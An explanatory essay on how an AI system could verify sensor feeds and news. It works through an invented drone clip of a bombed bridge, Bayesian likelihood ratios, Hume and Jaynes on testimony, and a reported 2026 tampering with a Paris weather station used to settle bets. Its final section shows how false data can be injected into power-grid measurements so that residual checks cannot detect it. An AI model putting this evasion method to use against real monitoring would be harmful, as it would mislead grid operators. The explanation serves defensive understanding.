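# Can an AI system verify its own sensor data and news?

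## From an event to a machine's report of it

An AI system learns of events in the world only through feeds. A feed is any stream of data that reaches the system from outside, such as drone video, instrument readings, documents or the text of news articles. Verifying a feed means finding out whether its contents support the conclusion that someone wants to draw from them. Archivists, court investigators and newsroom fact-checkers also do this work, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

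An AI system can verify its own inputs up to a point. It can test an input in many ways, and good tests reduce doubt, sometimes to very little, but the result of each test is another input. To check a suspect video, the system can compare the hills in it with a map, call up a second camera, run a program that looks for traces of editing, or ask a human operator. The map, the second picture, the program's score and the operator's reply also come in as data, by routes that can fail.

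Philosophers call this difficulty epistemic circularity. William Alston, who first used the term in this sense, argued that nobody can show a basic source of belief, such as perception or memory, to be reliable without relying at some point on that same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* discusses his argument along with a case from Jonathan Vogel. A driver named Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge indicates. To find out whether the gauge is reliable, she checks it often and writes down both the reading and the state of the tank each time. But she knows the state of the tank only from the gauge, so the two records always match, and they would match even if the needle were stuck.

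Roxanne would learn more from a dipstick, because it can show a different level from a stuck needle. A test is worth running if its result could have been different had the input been wrong. But she would have to look at the dipstick, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* says that there seems to be no evidence for the reliability of perception that does not rest on further perceptions. Alston still held that if perception is in fact reliable, a person who uses perception to check it can end up with a justified belief that it is, though he complained that a crystal-ball gazer can make the same conditional claim.

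### A clip of a bridge

In an invented case, an AI system plans routes for a relief agency's lorries. One morning it receives a forty-second drone clip, passed on through a social media account, that shows smoke rising from the middle span of a road bridge. A caption gives the bridge's name and that day's date. Within the hour, the system also receives reports from three news outlets that a missile struck the bridge at dawn. It has to decide whether to reroute the lorries.

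The system's belief about the bridge forms in seven stages: the event, the sensor, the transmission, the file, the interpretation, the comparison with other sources, and the belief itself. The process can go wrong at any stage, even before a camera is involved. Someone who wants the bridge to look damaged can light smoke pots on the deck, and a working drone will then film real smoke.

The sensor turns light into numbers and adds a position and a time. If the drone's positioning receiver is off by a few kilometres, the recording carries the coordinates of a different bridge. The drone then sends its video by radio to a ground station, and from there it travels over the internet. Someone with access to the link can replace the live picture with last year's footage. Archivists have the same concern about office records. Duranti (2004), in *Definition of Electronic Records in the Public Sector*,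 held that nobody should presume an electronic record is authentic without evidence that it was not replaced, modified or corrupted as it moved across space or time.

The file that reaches the system may be a copy of a copy. Platforms often re-encode the videos that people upload. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a handbook that the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) published in 2022, warns that the metadata (data about the file, such as its date and place of creation) then describe the new file, not the original. The creation date on the bridge clip may be only the time of the upload.

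Up to this point there are only pixels. Software has to interpret them as a statement about the world, and a vision model may mistake the smoke of a burning lorry for the smoke of a missile strike. The system then compares its statement with the three news reports, which arrived by separate routes and began with a witness rather than a camera. The reports agree with the clip and with each other, but this may be because all three journalists relied on the same stranger's post. Such a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several apparently separate sources wrong, can also affect technical checks. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of ways to check images and videos, point out that two signals which look independent may both fail once someone has run the picture through an image generator again.

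The route ends in a belief, which here means the probability that the system assigns to a statement and acts on. A careless design stores the statement without the probability. The system's memory then holds "bridge destroyed" with no link to the clip or the articles, so it doesn't change when one of the outlets withdraws its story in the afternoon.

The system comes last in this chain and has to infer what happened earlier. Jia and colleagues distinguish what a checker can inspect (the picture, any attached records and the surrounding context) from the history that produced it, which the checker mostly cannot see. Two checkers can look at identical pixels and reach different assessments because only one of them can confirm the history. The record of where a file came from and what people or programs did to it is called its provenance. This record is often incomplete. For example, if the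 owner of the social media account cropped the clip with an ordinary editing program, the record may not include the crop.

### What "verified" can mean

If an analyst tells the relief agency that the clip is "verified", she may mean that the file is authentic, that its description is right, or that the event happened, which are three separate claims.

A file is authentic if the stated source recorded it at the stated time and nobody has altered it since. Duranti instead defines authenticity as the trustworthiness of a record as a record, meaning that it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. She distinguishes this from reliability, the record's ability to stand for the facts it is about. OHCHR's handbook adopts a narrower archival sense for stored evidence, in which an item is authentic if it has stayed unchanged since investigators collected it. If somebody fakes a clip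 on Monday and an investigator downloads it on Tuesday, the clip can count as authentic under this definition as long as the archive keeps it unchanged. The handbook notes that lawyers use the word differently.

Several tools help assess whether media is authentic. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes Content Credentials, an open standard for attaching a cryptographically signed provenance record to a media file, so that later tampering with the file or the record can be detected. A watermark is a hidden signal that software places in an image, sound or video so that other software can identify its origin. A detector relies on neither a record nor a watermark and estimates from the content alone whether an image, sound or video was generated or altered. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that credentials and detectors address different questions.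 Neither can establish whether a missile set a bridge on fire.

Even if these tools confirmed that the drone recorded the bridge clip at dawn today, that the signature is valid, and that nobody has altered a pixel, the caption could still be wrong. Perhaps the drone filmed a similar bridge downstream, and whoever posted the clip named the better-known one. A system that accepted the caption would then have misread the clip, meaning that it drew a wrong conclusion about what, where or when from authentic material. The clip would not be evidence either way about whether a missile also struck the bridge named in the caption.

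The caption can also be right about the place and time even though no strike happened. The recording may show smoke on the middle span of the named bridge this morning, but the smoke may come from a lorry whose engine caught fire, or from smoke pots lit to deceive viewers. If the drone's operator lit the smoke pots, his signature on the recording is still valid. For this reason, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), ties trust in the content to trust in the signer. C2PA likewise says in the explainer for its own standard that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

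Finding that a clip is not authentic also doesn't settle whether the event happened. A missile may have hit the bridge at dawn, with no camera nearby, and someone may have generated a clip to accompany the news. That clip is not authentic, nor is it fabricated, if "fabricated" means made or altered to show something that did not happen. A system that concluded the bridge was intact because a detector labelled the clip "generated" would send its lorries to a broken bridge.

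Researchers who build automatic checkers disagree about how to treat that case. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) presents an AI agent that checks posts combining an image with text and gives each post one of four labels: real, false text, manipulated or AI-generated image, or mismatch between image and text. This scheme counts a generated image as a fault in itself. It usefully distinguishes a false article from a true one with the wrong photograph. But each post gets only one primary label, and a post about the bridge could easily combine an altered clip with a false story.

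Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, instead judged images without regard to how they were made. They labelled 10,174 images "supported" or "refuted" according to whether the situation shown was factual. Some of the supported images are AI-generated pictures of things that did occur. Their agent receives an image with no caption and must decide what to check: whether the event or the relationship between the people shown is real, whether the visible details are right, and whether the picture appears in its true context. It searches the web, compares reference photographs, and returns to the image when a search result suggests a new place to look. Wang and colleagues stress that material about the right place may concern the wrong day. The bridge system would face this problem at once, since an article about a strike on the same bridge last spring is not evidence of what happened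 this morning.

The scheme of Wang and colleagues is closer to the question that matters for a route planner. But the checker has to do much more, because examining the pixels alone can't settle that question.

### How checks err

A check gives a false positive when it reports something that is not true, and a false negative when it misses something that is. For a detector of fake images, a false positive means calling an authentic image fake, and a false negative means passing a fake as authentic. Both terms depend on what is being checked. If the system is checking whether a missile struck the bridge, the burning lorry produces a false positive, even though no detector has made a mistake.

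A checker can avoid nearly all errors of one kind by making many of the other. Wang and colleagues tested models on 1,527 of their images. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the images by eye without searching, caught 97% of the refuted images but accepted only 29% of the supported ones. Another model, GLM-4.6V, accepted 95% of the supported images but caught only 24% of the refuted ones. The first model rejected most images and the second accepted most, so neither high score is evidence of skill. The agent that Wang and colleagues trained for the task was more even. It accepted 80% of the supported images and caught 78% of the refuted ones, but still got about one in five of each kind wrong.

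They also scored, by a strict standard, whether each answer came with sufficient evidence. Web searches made far more difference to this score than to the verdicts. The balanced accuracy (the average of the two success rates) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 76% by eye and 78% with the search tools, while the share of its answers with sufficient evidence rose from 4% to 50%. A model that judges by eye is often right, but it can seldom give users the evidence they need to decide about a particular bridge.

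The harm a given error rate does depends on the base rate, which is how common something is before considering the evidence about a particular case. Three quarters of the images in that test were false, so a model that labels almost everything false would be right most of the time. On an ordinary drone feed, where nearly every image is what it seems to be, the same model would reject about seven in ten of the true images to catch a rare false one. Jia and colleagues therefore count a signal as insufficient if it yields too many false positives for the expected frequency of what it is meant to detect, however well it survives copying and compression.

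The bridge case involves at least two base rates: the share of fakes among clips that reach the system from accounts of this kind, and how often missiles hit bridges in this district on a given morning. Smoke on a bridge in a quiet region usually has a more ordinary cause than a missile, but in a district under daily bombardment a missile may be the more likely cause. The same clip should therefore leave the system with different beliefs in the two places. How far the clip should move the system from its starting belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable such a clip is if the strike happened divided by how probable it is if the strike did not.

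After all the checks, some probability remains that the inputs are fabricated or misread. Whether this residual probability is small enough depends on what the system is about to do. Jia and colleagues give the example of a detector score that is strong enough to queue a file for human review but far too weak to support a public accusation. If the relief agency sends its lorries by another road and the bridge turns out to be intact, it loses an hour. It could reasonably reroute them based on the clip and the three articles alone, but it should not name whoever fired the missile on the same evidence.

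## How far a report should raise the probability of an event

To decide about the lorries, the system needs the probability that a missile struck the bridge, given the captioned clip it has received. The physicist E. T. Jaynes wrote in his textbook *Probability Theory* that viewers of the television evening news learn only that a reporter claimed an event happened in a certain way, not that it did (passage reprinted in Stults, 2009, *Converging and diverging views*). The same is true of the clip, so the calculation has to start from how often such a clip arrives when there has been a strike and how often one arrives when there hasn't.

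### Bayes' rule applied to the bridge

Bayes' rule turns those two frequencies into a belief. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, ranked it as perhaps the most important rule people have for understanding the world, because it fixes exactly how an observation should change what they believed before. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something happened divided by the probability that it did not:

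odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose missiles hit this bridge on 1% of mornings, so the starting odds of a strike are 1 to 99. (All figures in the bridge case are invented.) If there has been a strike, the system receives a clip like this one with probability 0.9, since somebody nearby usually films it. If there has been no strike, the system still receives a clip that appears to show one with probability 0.03.

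The 0.03 is the sum of a 0.02 probability that the clip is authentic but misread and a 0.01 probability that it is fabricated. A misread clip might show a burning lorry or a different bridge. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.03, or 30. This raises the odds of a strike from 1:99 to 30:99, and the probability from 1% to about 23%.

Counting mornings gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 mornings, 100 have a strike, and 90 of those also have a clip. On the other 9,900 mornings, there are 198 misread clips and 99 fabricated ones. Of the 387 clips in total, 90 come from real strikes. A clip therefore raises the probability of a strike from 1% to about 23%, so the clip is still probably wrong.

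The system now runs a manipulation detector on the clip. The detector passes 95% of authentic clips and 40% of fabricated ones. Some counts below are fractions because they are averages.

| Clips in 10,000 mornings | Strike | No strike, misread | No strike, fabricated | Probability of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clips | 90 | 198 | 99 | 23% |
| Clips that pass the manipulation check | 85.5 | 188.1 | 39.6 | 27% |
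| Clips that fail it | 4.5 | 9.9 | 59.4 | 6% |
| Clips that pass a perfect manipulation check | 90 | 198 | 0 | 31% |

Passing the check raises the probability only from 23% to 27%. Even a check that caught every fabrication and never rejected an authentic clip would raise it only to 31%, because most of the doubt comes from the 198 misread clips, which are authentic and would still pass.

A check of the same quality is more useful if it addresses the larger source of error. Suppose an analyst compares the hills, the shadows and the shape of the smoke with the caption, and passes 95% of correctly described clips and 40% of misread ones. She also passes 95% of fabricated clips, because their makers included the right hills. A pass raises the probability of a strike to 33%, and a perfect version of her check would raise it to 48%.

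If a clip fails the manipulation check, the probability of a strike is still 6%, six times the starting figure, because the program also fails a few authentic clips of real strikes. The example overstates how much a failure counts against a strike, because it leaves out clips that people generate to illustrate true news.

In a district where missiles hit the bridge on 30% of mornings, the same clip raises the system's probability of a strike to 93%. If forgery becomes easy and the probability of a fabricated clip rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the likelihood ratio drops to 7.5 and the clip raises the system's probability from 1% to only 7%. Passing the manipulation check then matters more, because it nearly doubles that probability, to 13%. The pass rates of 95% and 40% also vary, because measured error rates change with the kind of image and what has happened to the file.

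### The ceiling on what a report can prove

The bridge clip has a limit that no improvement in its coverage of real strikes could remove. Write w for the probability that such a report arrives although the event did not happen. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report given the event, divided by w. The top number is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. Therefore

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / w

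For the clip, w is 0.03, so the ratio cannot exceed about 33. If every strike produced a clip, the system would put the probability of a strike at 25% instead of 23%. Even a perfect check for editing would only lower w to 0.02, which would limit the ratio to 50.

w is easily confused with the share of reports that turn out to be wrong. In the example, w is 3%, but 77% of the clips that arrive are wrong because mornings without a strike are so much more common than mornings with one. A source can stay silent on nearly every day without a strike and still be wrong most of the times it reports one.

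Running the calculation backwards shows how strong the evidence must be to reach a given level of confidence. Going from 1% to 95% means raising the odds from 1 to 99 to 19 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 1,881, so w can be at most about one in 1,900. The limit applies to a body of evidence as well as to a single report. If one planted story could produce the clip and all three news articles, the probability of that story limits how much the four together can raise the probability of the event.

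A system's record partly determines how small it may take w to be. If it has watched n mornings without a strike and has never received a false report of one, Laplace's rule of succession puts w at 1/(n + 2) for the next morning, rather than at zero, which would be too confident for any finite record. The rule assumes that the mornings are alike and that every error rate seemed equally plausible at the start. After 998 clean mornings, w is one in a thousand, so the likelihood ratio can be at most 1,000, enough to raise a 1% prior to about 91%. A forger who waits for the one morning that matters breaks the assumption that the mornings are alike, so the record justifies less confidence against him than the formula gives.

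A report of an improbable event can still be credible, because there are usually many ways for a report to be wrong. Suppose a river gauge can show any of 10,000 equally probable levels, and on 1% of occasions a fault makes it show one at random. Before the gauge shows 4,317 millimetres, the probability of that exact level is one in 10,000. But a faulty gauge would show that number only once in 10,000 faults, so w, the probability of getting this reading if it is wrong, is about one in a million, and the reading deserves 99% confidence. Now suppose that the 1% consists of occasions when somebody takes control of the gauge and sets it to 4,317 on purpose. Then w is 0.01, and the same reading leaves the probability of that level at about 1%. Fabrication can therefore do far more damage than random malfunction at the same rate, because a forger picks the value he wants people to believe.

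### Why the doubt should never reach zero

The idea that belief in a report should depend on how easily the report could be false is much older than the formula. In his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*, the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony has no built-in connection with the facts, and that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that witnesses are usually right. When a witness reports something rare, that experience conflicts with the experience that such things seldom happen, and the report becomes less convincing in proportion to how unusual the event is.

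Hume put the test as a comparison. When someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the person "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event really took place. His two alternatives correspond closely to fabricated and misread. In modern terms, the report makes the event more likely than not only if

P(event) × P(report if event) > P(no event) × w

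For the bridge clip, the left side is 0.009 and the right side is 0.0297, so the clip fails. Hume proposed subtracting the weaker body of experience from the stronger instead of multiplying in this way. His method is cruder but tends toward the same conclusion.

Hume also listed reasons to doubt testimony: the witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. Each is a reason to raise w, as is the pleasure people take in passing on a story. He noticed that in country towns, once two young people of equal rank had met twice, the whole neighbourhood said they would marry, and that sensible people ignored such reports until they had better evidence. Sharing footage of an explosion has some of the same appeal.

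One of Hume's examples shows the opposite danger, of doubting a report too much. An Indian prince refused to believe the first accounts of frost, which were true. Hume thought that the prince reasoned justly, because nothing in his experience resembled frost, and that he was entitled to ask for very strong testimony. Reports from enough travellers could have changed the prince's mind if he had thought frost very unlikely, but not if he had given it a probability of exactly zero.

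Lindley turned this into a formal requirement. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Lindley thought it unreasonable to hold out against all possible evidence, and he proposed that nobody should give probability zero to any of a finite set of possible values. He called this Cromwell's rule, because Oliver Cromwell had advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a Cambridge programme on the public understanding of risk, also forbids a probability of 1. Both versions exempt matters of logic, such as the millionth digit of pi, which a long and accurate calculation can settle.

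For a system that reads feeds, the dangerous mistake is usually to give error a probability of zero. If the designers left out the possibility that a clip could be fabricated or misread, w is zero, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and one clip raises the probability of a strike from 1% to certainty. Suppose a driver then phones to say that he has just crossed the bridge. The system can't conclude that the clip was wrong, because it gave that no chance. It has to conclude that the driver is lying or that the bridge was rebuilt within hours, and its explanations become less plausible as more good evidence arrives.

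Lindley described a milder version of the same failure. A scientist who is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros comes from something like a fair coin will still give even chances for the next digit after a hundred zeros in a row, and he breaks no rule of probability. A more flexible scientist, who allows for a biased coin, learns from the hundred zeros. But if the ones and zeros strictly alternate, he too gives even chances, because his model doesn't let one result depend on the last. Each richer model still misses some patterns. Lindley's practical advice was to work with a simple model while its probability is near one, and to be ready to abandon it when unexpected data arrive. Similarly, a route planner can treat the drone's coordinates as correct on most mornings if it can still detect when they are wrong.

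The same point can be stated compactly using the logarithm of the odds, which each new piece of evidence raises or lowers by some amount. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* observes that probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far away on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence can move a belief there from a probability in between. A system that reports certainty about a distant event must therefore have started out certain or rounded its probability.

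### Jaynes and the deception hypotheses

Cromwell's rule doesn't specify how much doubt to keep. In *Queer uses for probability theory*, a chapter of his textbook, Jaynes (2003) agreed that a probability of zero is too dogmatic even for extrasensory perception, then showed how much depends on the alternatives that a calculation includes. His example, in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, was a published experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards. Chance alone would have given her one correct guess in five, or about 7,420 in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. The report credited her with 9,410, more than 25 standard deviations above that.

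Jaynes calculated that if chance and telepathy were the only two explanations, a researcher who did not start with a very low probability for telepathy would end up with one that has more than a hundred nines after the decimal point. Yet he did not believe the telepathy explanation, and he thought his disbelief was rational. The calculation had left out everything else that could have produced the report: mistakes in the record, a small mirror that the experimenters failed to notice, the omission of Mrs Stewart's bad days, or an invented experiment. He called all of these deception, whether or not anybody meant to deceive.

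A good deception produces the reported score about as easily as real telepathy does. The score therefore rules out chance but doesn't change the odds of telepathy relative to deception, and neither would a longer run of correct guesses. Jaynes put his starting probability for telepathy at one in ten billion. If the deceptions together had a starting probability of one in ten thousand (an assumed figure, not his), telepathy ends at about one in a million, and deception accounts for almost all the rest.

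Jaynes also concluded from this that a sensational report has the opposite effect from the one its author intended. The figures above only half support him, since belief in deception rises sharply but belief in telepathy also rises, from one in ten billion to one in a million. A reader who commented on Stults's post objected similarly that even a deceitful opponent is presumably a little more likely to make a claim when it is true, so hearing the claim should never make it less probable. But some reports do make their own claims less probable. If a ministry announces that a bridge is "fully open" only on days when something has hit it, the announcement is evidence that it isn't. For a report to have this effect, its source must be more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true, not merely unreliable.

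A surprising claim becomes easier to believe when there are fewer ways it could be false. Jaynes and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, developed a method of analysing nuclear magnetic resonance signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. Other researchers did not believe them at first, and Jaynes thought they would have more readily accepted a claim of a 50% improvement. The two persuaded people by giving away the programs, which let doubters test the method on data they chose themselves. A relief agency similarly reduces the ways a report could be false when it chooses which camera to check and when, because a forger cannot know in advance what footage to fake.

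Jaynes also granted that educated people can be wrong to disbelieve a report. When the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as folklore. A fall at Laigle, France, in 1803 left fragments to study, and scientists, including Laplace, changed their minds. The evidence could persuade them because they had given such falls a very low probability rather than zero.

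### Hypotheses that predict the same data

Deception explained Mrs Stewart's score as well as telepathy did, but only because nobody had looked behind the mirror. Further investigation could have distinguished the two explanations. The problem is harder when a hypothesis is so complete that no investigation could distinguish it from the alternatives.

Suppose that the bridge is intact, but somebody who controls every feed makes each one look exactly as it would if the bridge were broken. Every frame, coordinate and article then has the same probability under this hypothesis as under the hypothesis that the bridge really is broken. The likelihood ratio for each is therefore 1, so no number of them can change the odds between the two hypotheses. Lindley applied the same point to scientific disputes, advising two scientists who disagree to look for an observation to which their theories give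 substantially different probabilities.

If a forger's small mistakes make each observed frame 1% less probable as a forgery than as an honest recording, and the mistakes are independent, a thousand such frames favour the honest explanation by a factor of more than 20,000. Collecting more data therefore helps to distinguish honest recordings from forgeries unless the forger makes no mistakes.

Philosophers call the possibility that all of one's inputs are false a sceptical hypothesis. Descartes imagined a demon who feeds a person false experiences, and later writers a brain in a vat that receives its sensations from a computer. Philosophers have responded to such hypotheses in several ways.

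Bertrand Russell, and later Jonathan Vogel, argued that an ordinary world explains experience better than a deception does, because a deceiver would have to imitate a world with bridges and rivers while keeping something else going behind it. In Bayesian terms, this argument concerns the starting probability of deception, not the data. It assumes that the better or simpler explanation is more likely to be true, which a sceptic need not accept.

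G. E. Moore said he was more certain that he had two hands than he could be of any premise in a sceptic's argument that he might not have them, so he rejected one of the premises. Critics object that this assumes what the sceptic questions. Still, Moore's comparison of certainties resembles Hume's comparison of improbabilities, and it fairly describes how people revise their beliefs.

Fred Dretske held that knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. A visitor to a zoo knows that the animal in the pen is a zebra, although she hasn't checked that it isn't a mule painted with stripes. It is hard to say what makes an alternative relevant. A system doesn't need to rule out a forged feed from a camera on a quiet road, but it has to test for forgery in a war where both armies publish faked footage every week.

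Hume argued in *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* that extreme doubt may be impossible to refute by argument, but that nobody can live by it, and that it should make us permanently more cautious. These replies give a system reason to keep the probability of total fabrication small, but not to set it at exactly zero. They also give it reason to stop trying to lower that probability with more data of a kind that the fabrication hypothesis already predicts.

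Practical doubts rarely need such a perfect deceiver, but a critic who wants to dismiss a clip can always invent one after the fact. He can say that somebody forged exactly these pixels, shadows included. This hypothesis fits perfectly because he designed it to, but it must start with a low probability, since a forger could have made countless other clips. The same care applies to oddities in the picture. Lindley remarked that every observation has something unusual about it, and that what matters is whether a reasonable alternative explains it. A strange shadow on the bridge counts against the clip only to the extent that forgeries have such shadows more often than real recordings do.

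### Acting on an uncertain report

An AI system doesn't need certainty to make a decision. If doubt never reaches zero and every check produces another input that could be doubted, a cautious system that waits for certainty might keep checking forever while the lorries stand in the yard. The statistician Persi Diaconis (2003) describes the same problem in people, who can think endlessly and end up doing nothing. *The philosophy of statistics* (Lindley, 2000) presents decision-making as a development of the same probability calculus, and for the bridge this adds only a short step.

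Let p be the probability of a strike. For simplicity, treat the bridge as impassable if a missile hit it and as open otherwise. If the agency reroutes and the bridge is open, it pays F, the cost of a false alarm. If it keeps to the usual road and the bridge is broken, it pays M, the cost of a miss. Both costs are measured against what the right choice would have cost. Rerouting costs (1 − p) × F on average, and keeping to the road costs p × M. Rerouting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

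p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a needless detour delays the convoy by one hour, and driving to a broken bridge and back delays it by nine. The agency should then reroute if the probability that the bridge is broken is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The clip has raised that probability to 23%, so the agency should reroute even though the clip is probably wrong, just as householders insure against fires they don't expect.

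Other decisions based on the same clip have other thresholds. The threshold for publicly accusing an army of the strike is 99% if a false accusation would do 99 times as much harm as delaying a true one. Reaching 99% from 1% requires a likelihood ratio of 9,801, and this clip's is at most about 33. The agency can therefore tell before running any program that the clip will not support the accusation. It would need evidence with a much smaller chance of being wrong, as well as evidence about who fired.

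The agency can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop checking. A check is useful only if one of its possible results would change the decision. The manipulation check meets this condition because a clip that fails it leaves the probability at 6%, below the threshold, and the lorries would then keep to the usual road. About 19% of clips fail. For those, the convoy would lose an average of 0.94 hours by rerouting and 0.55 hours on the usual road, so changing the decision saves 0.39 hours. Averaged over all clips, the check saves about four and a half minutes. The agency should therefore run the check if it can be done while the crews are loading, but the convoy should not wait ten minutes for the result.

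Without further information, the agency's best choice is to reroute, which wastes an hour on the 77% of such mornings when there has been no strike. Perfect information would therefore save 46 minutes on average, and an imperfect check would save less, so no check is worth waiting more than 46 minutes for. The agency can stop checking its checks when the next one would take more time than it is expected to save, even though none of them is beyond doubt.

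Higher stakes can make a check useless. Suppose a miss loses 49 hours instead of nine because a second missile might hit the stranded convoy. The threshold drops to 2%, and the agency should reroute whether the clip passes or fails the manipulation check. Easier forgery has the opposite effect. If fabricated clips arrive with probability 0.1, the system's probability after seeing the clip is only 7%, below the original 10% threshold. A pass raises it to 13%, which changes the decision, so the same check now saves about nine minutes on average.

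The agency can often send the lorries at once and choose the route later. The usual road may have a turn-off shortly before the bridge, where a scout can tell the drivers whether the bridge is open. If it is, they lose no time. If it is broken, they lose, say, half an hour compared with an immediate detour. At a 23% probability of a strike, this plan loses seven minutes on average, compared with 46 for rerouting from the start and more than two hours for driving on regardless. It works only if the scout's report doesn't depend on the feeds in doubt and the turn-off is outside the range of whatever may have hit the bridge.

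## False readings from a working sensor

The scout at the turn-off can look at the bridge, but an automated system often has only one instrument for the quantity it needs to measure. That instrument can give a false reading even when nothing in it is broken. This may have happened twice in April 2026 to a thermometer in Paris whose readings people had bet on.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

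Polymarket is an American platform where people bet on future events, including the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. It settled the Paris bets using readings from a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national forecaster Météo-France. The station's temperature reading jumped by 4 °C on the evening of 6 April and by 5 °C on the evening of 15 April, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Each jump produced the highest reading of the day.

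On 15 April the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then rose from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply. One user had bet $119 that 18 °C would not be the day's maximum and won $21,398, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Γαλλία*. That is about 180 times the stake, implying a market probability of roughly 0.6%. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported winnings of $14,000 for the earlier spike.

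A win of this kind is weak evidence of tampering, because somebody usually bets on an unlikely outcome, and a natural spike would have paid that person too. The betting pattern is slightly stronger evidence. Gazzetta.gr, citing the blockchain analysts Bubblemaps, reported that the stake on 15 April was 20 times the user's usual stake. The winner on 6 April had opened the account only two days earlier, according to Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*.

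The strongest public evidence comes from neighbouring stations, none of which recorded a similar change, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). Ta Nea dates the 12-minute rise to 6 April, but The Straits Times, which cites the station's data, dates it to 15 April.

Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, alerted Météo-France to both spikes. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali also noticed them, because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather at the airport meets set conditions. He thought somebody had probably put a heating device near the sensor. Users of Infoclimat's forum suggested a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed this.

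Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data-processing system. It told DL News that the complaint rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and on an analysis of the sensor data, but its spokesman declined to give details. *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, by the French gambling regulator ANJ, reports that the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an inquiry on 4 May and entrusted it to the national anti-cybercrime office. In July the regulator still said only that sensors might have been hacked. Boursorama's *La France bloque l'accès depuis son territoire au site de paris*, which quotes the regulator, mentions no suspect or charge, and none appears to have become public since. Polymarket says it is talking to the prosecutor's cybercrime unit.

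If somebody did heat the sensor, the equipment may have worked perfectly. The thermometer would have measured the air touching it, the station would have recorded the number, the network would have delivered it, and Polymarket would have applied its published rule. The reading would have been authentic, and a digital signature on it, like those some cameras attach to their files, would have been valid. The reading would have been false only if taken as a statement about the weather.

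The drop in humidity suggests that warm air really did reach the instrument. Warming air without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity, and a rise from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C lowers it by about a quarter. If an intruder had changed only the temperature figure in a database, the humidity reading would not have changed. A gust of warm, dry wind could have had the same effect as a hairdryer, but a change in the weather would probably have reached some of the neighbouring stations.

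### What redundant meters can catch

Neighbouring stations exposed the false Paris readings because all the stations measured nearly the same thing. Engineers build this kind of redundancy into systems on purpose. Suppose three meters measure the same quantity and read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0. The natural estimate is their average, 10.0. A residual is the gap between a reading and the estimate, and a monitoring program raises an alarm when the residuals are too large. The table combines the three residuals into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares.

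| Meters raised by 4 | Readings | Estimate | Combined residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.14 |
| The first | 14.1, 9.9, 10.0 | 11.3 | 3.39 |
| The first and second | 14.1, 13.9, 10.0 | 12.7 | 3.27 |
| All three | 14.1, 13.9, 14.0 | 14.0 | 0.14 |

If one meter is wrong, the residual is 24 times its normal size, and the operator can see which meter to discard. If two are wrong by the same amount, the alarm still goes off, but the correct third meter looks faulty. An operator who discards it will confidently accept the false reading of 14.0. If all three are wrong by the same amount, the residual is the same as before the attack, so no threshold can distinguish the attack from normal operation.

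### False data that fits the model

Power companies can't directly measure everything they need to know about a grid, so they estimate its state from power flow measurements taken by thousands of meters. They find bad meters by checking the residuals, which are the differences between the actual measurements and those the estimate predicts. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that an attacker can change the estimate without changing the residuals.

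Their model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities that make up the state, and e is the list of small measurement errors. H is a table of numbers with m rows and n columns that specifies how each reading depends on the state. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of the lines determine H. For the three meters above, x is a single number and H is a column of three ones.

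The control centre picks the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to the more precise meters. With the weights in a matrix W, the standard formula is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The residuals are z − Hx̂. Now an attacker chooses any error c that he wants in the estimate, calculates a = Hc, and adds a to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels to the identity matrix, which leaves c unchanged. The new residuals are

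(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

so they are the same as before. The control centre's estimate is wrong by c, and its test for bad data gives the same result as on an honest day. Raising all three meters by 4 is the simplest example, with c = 4.

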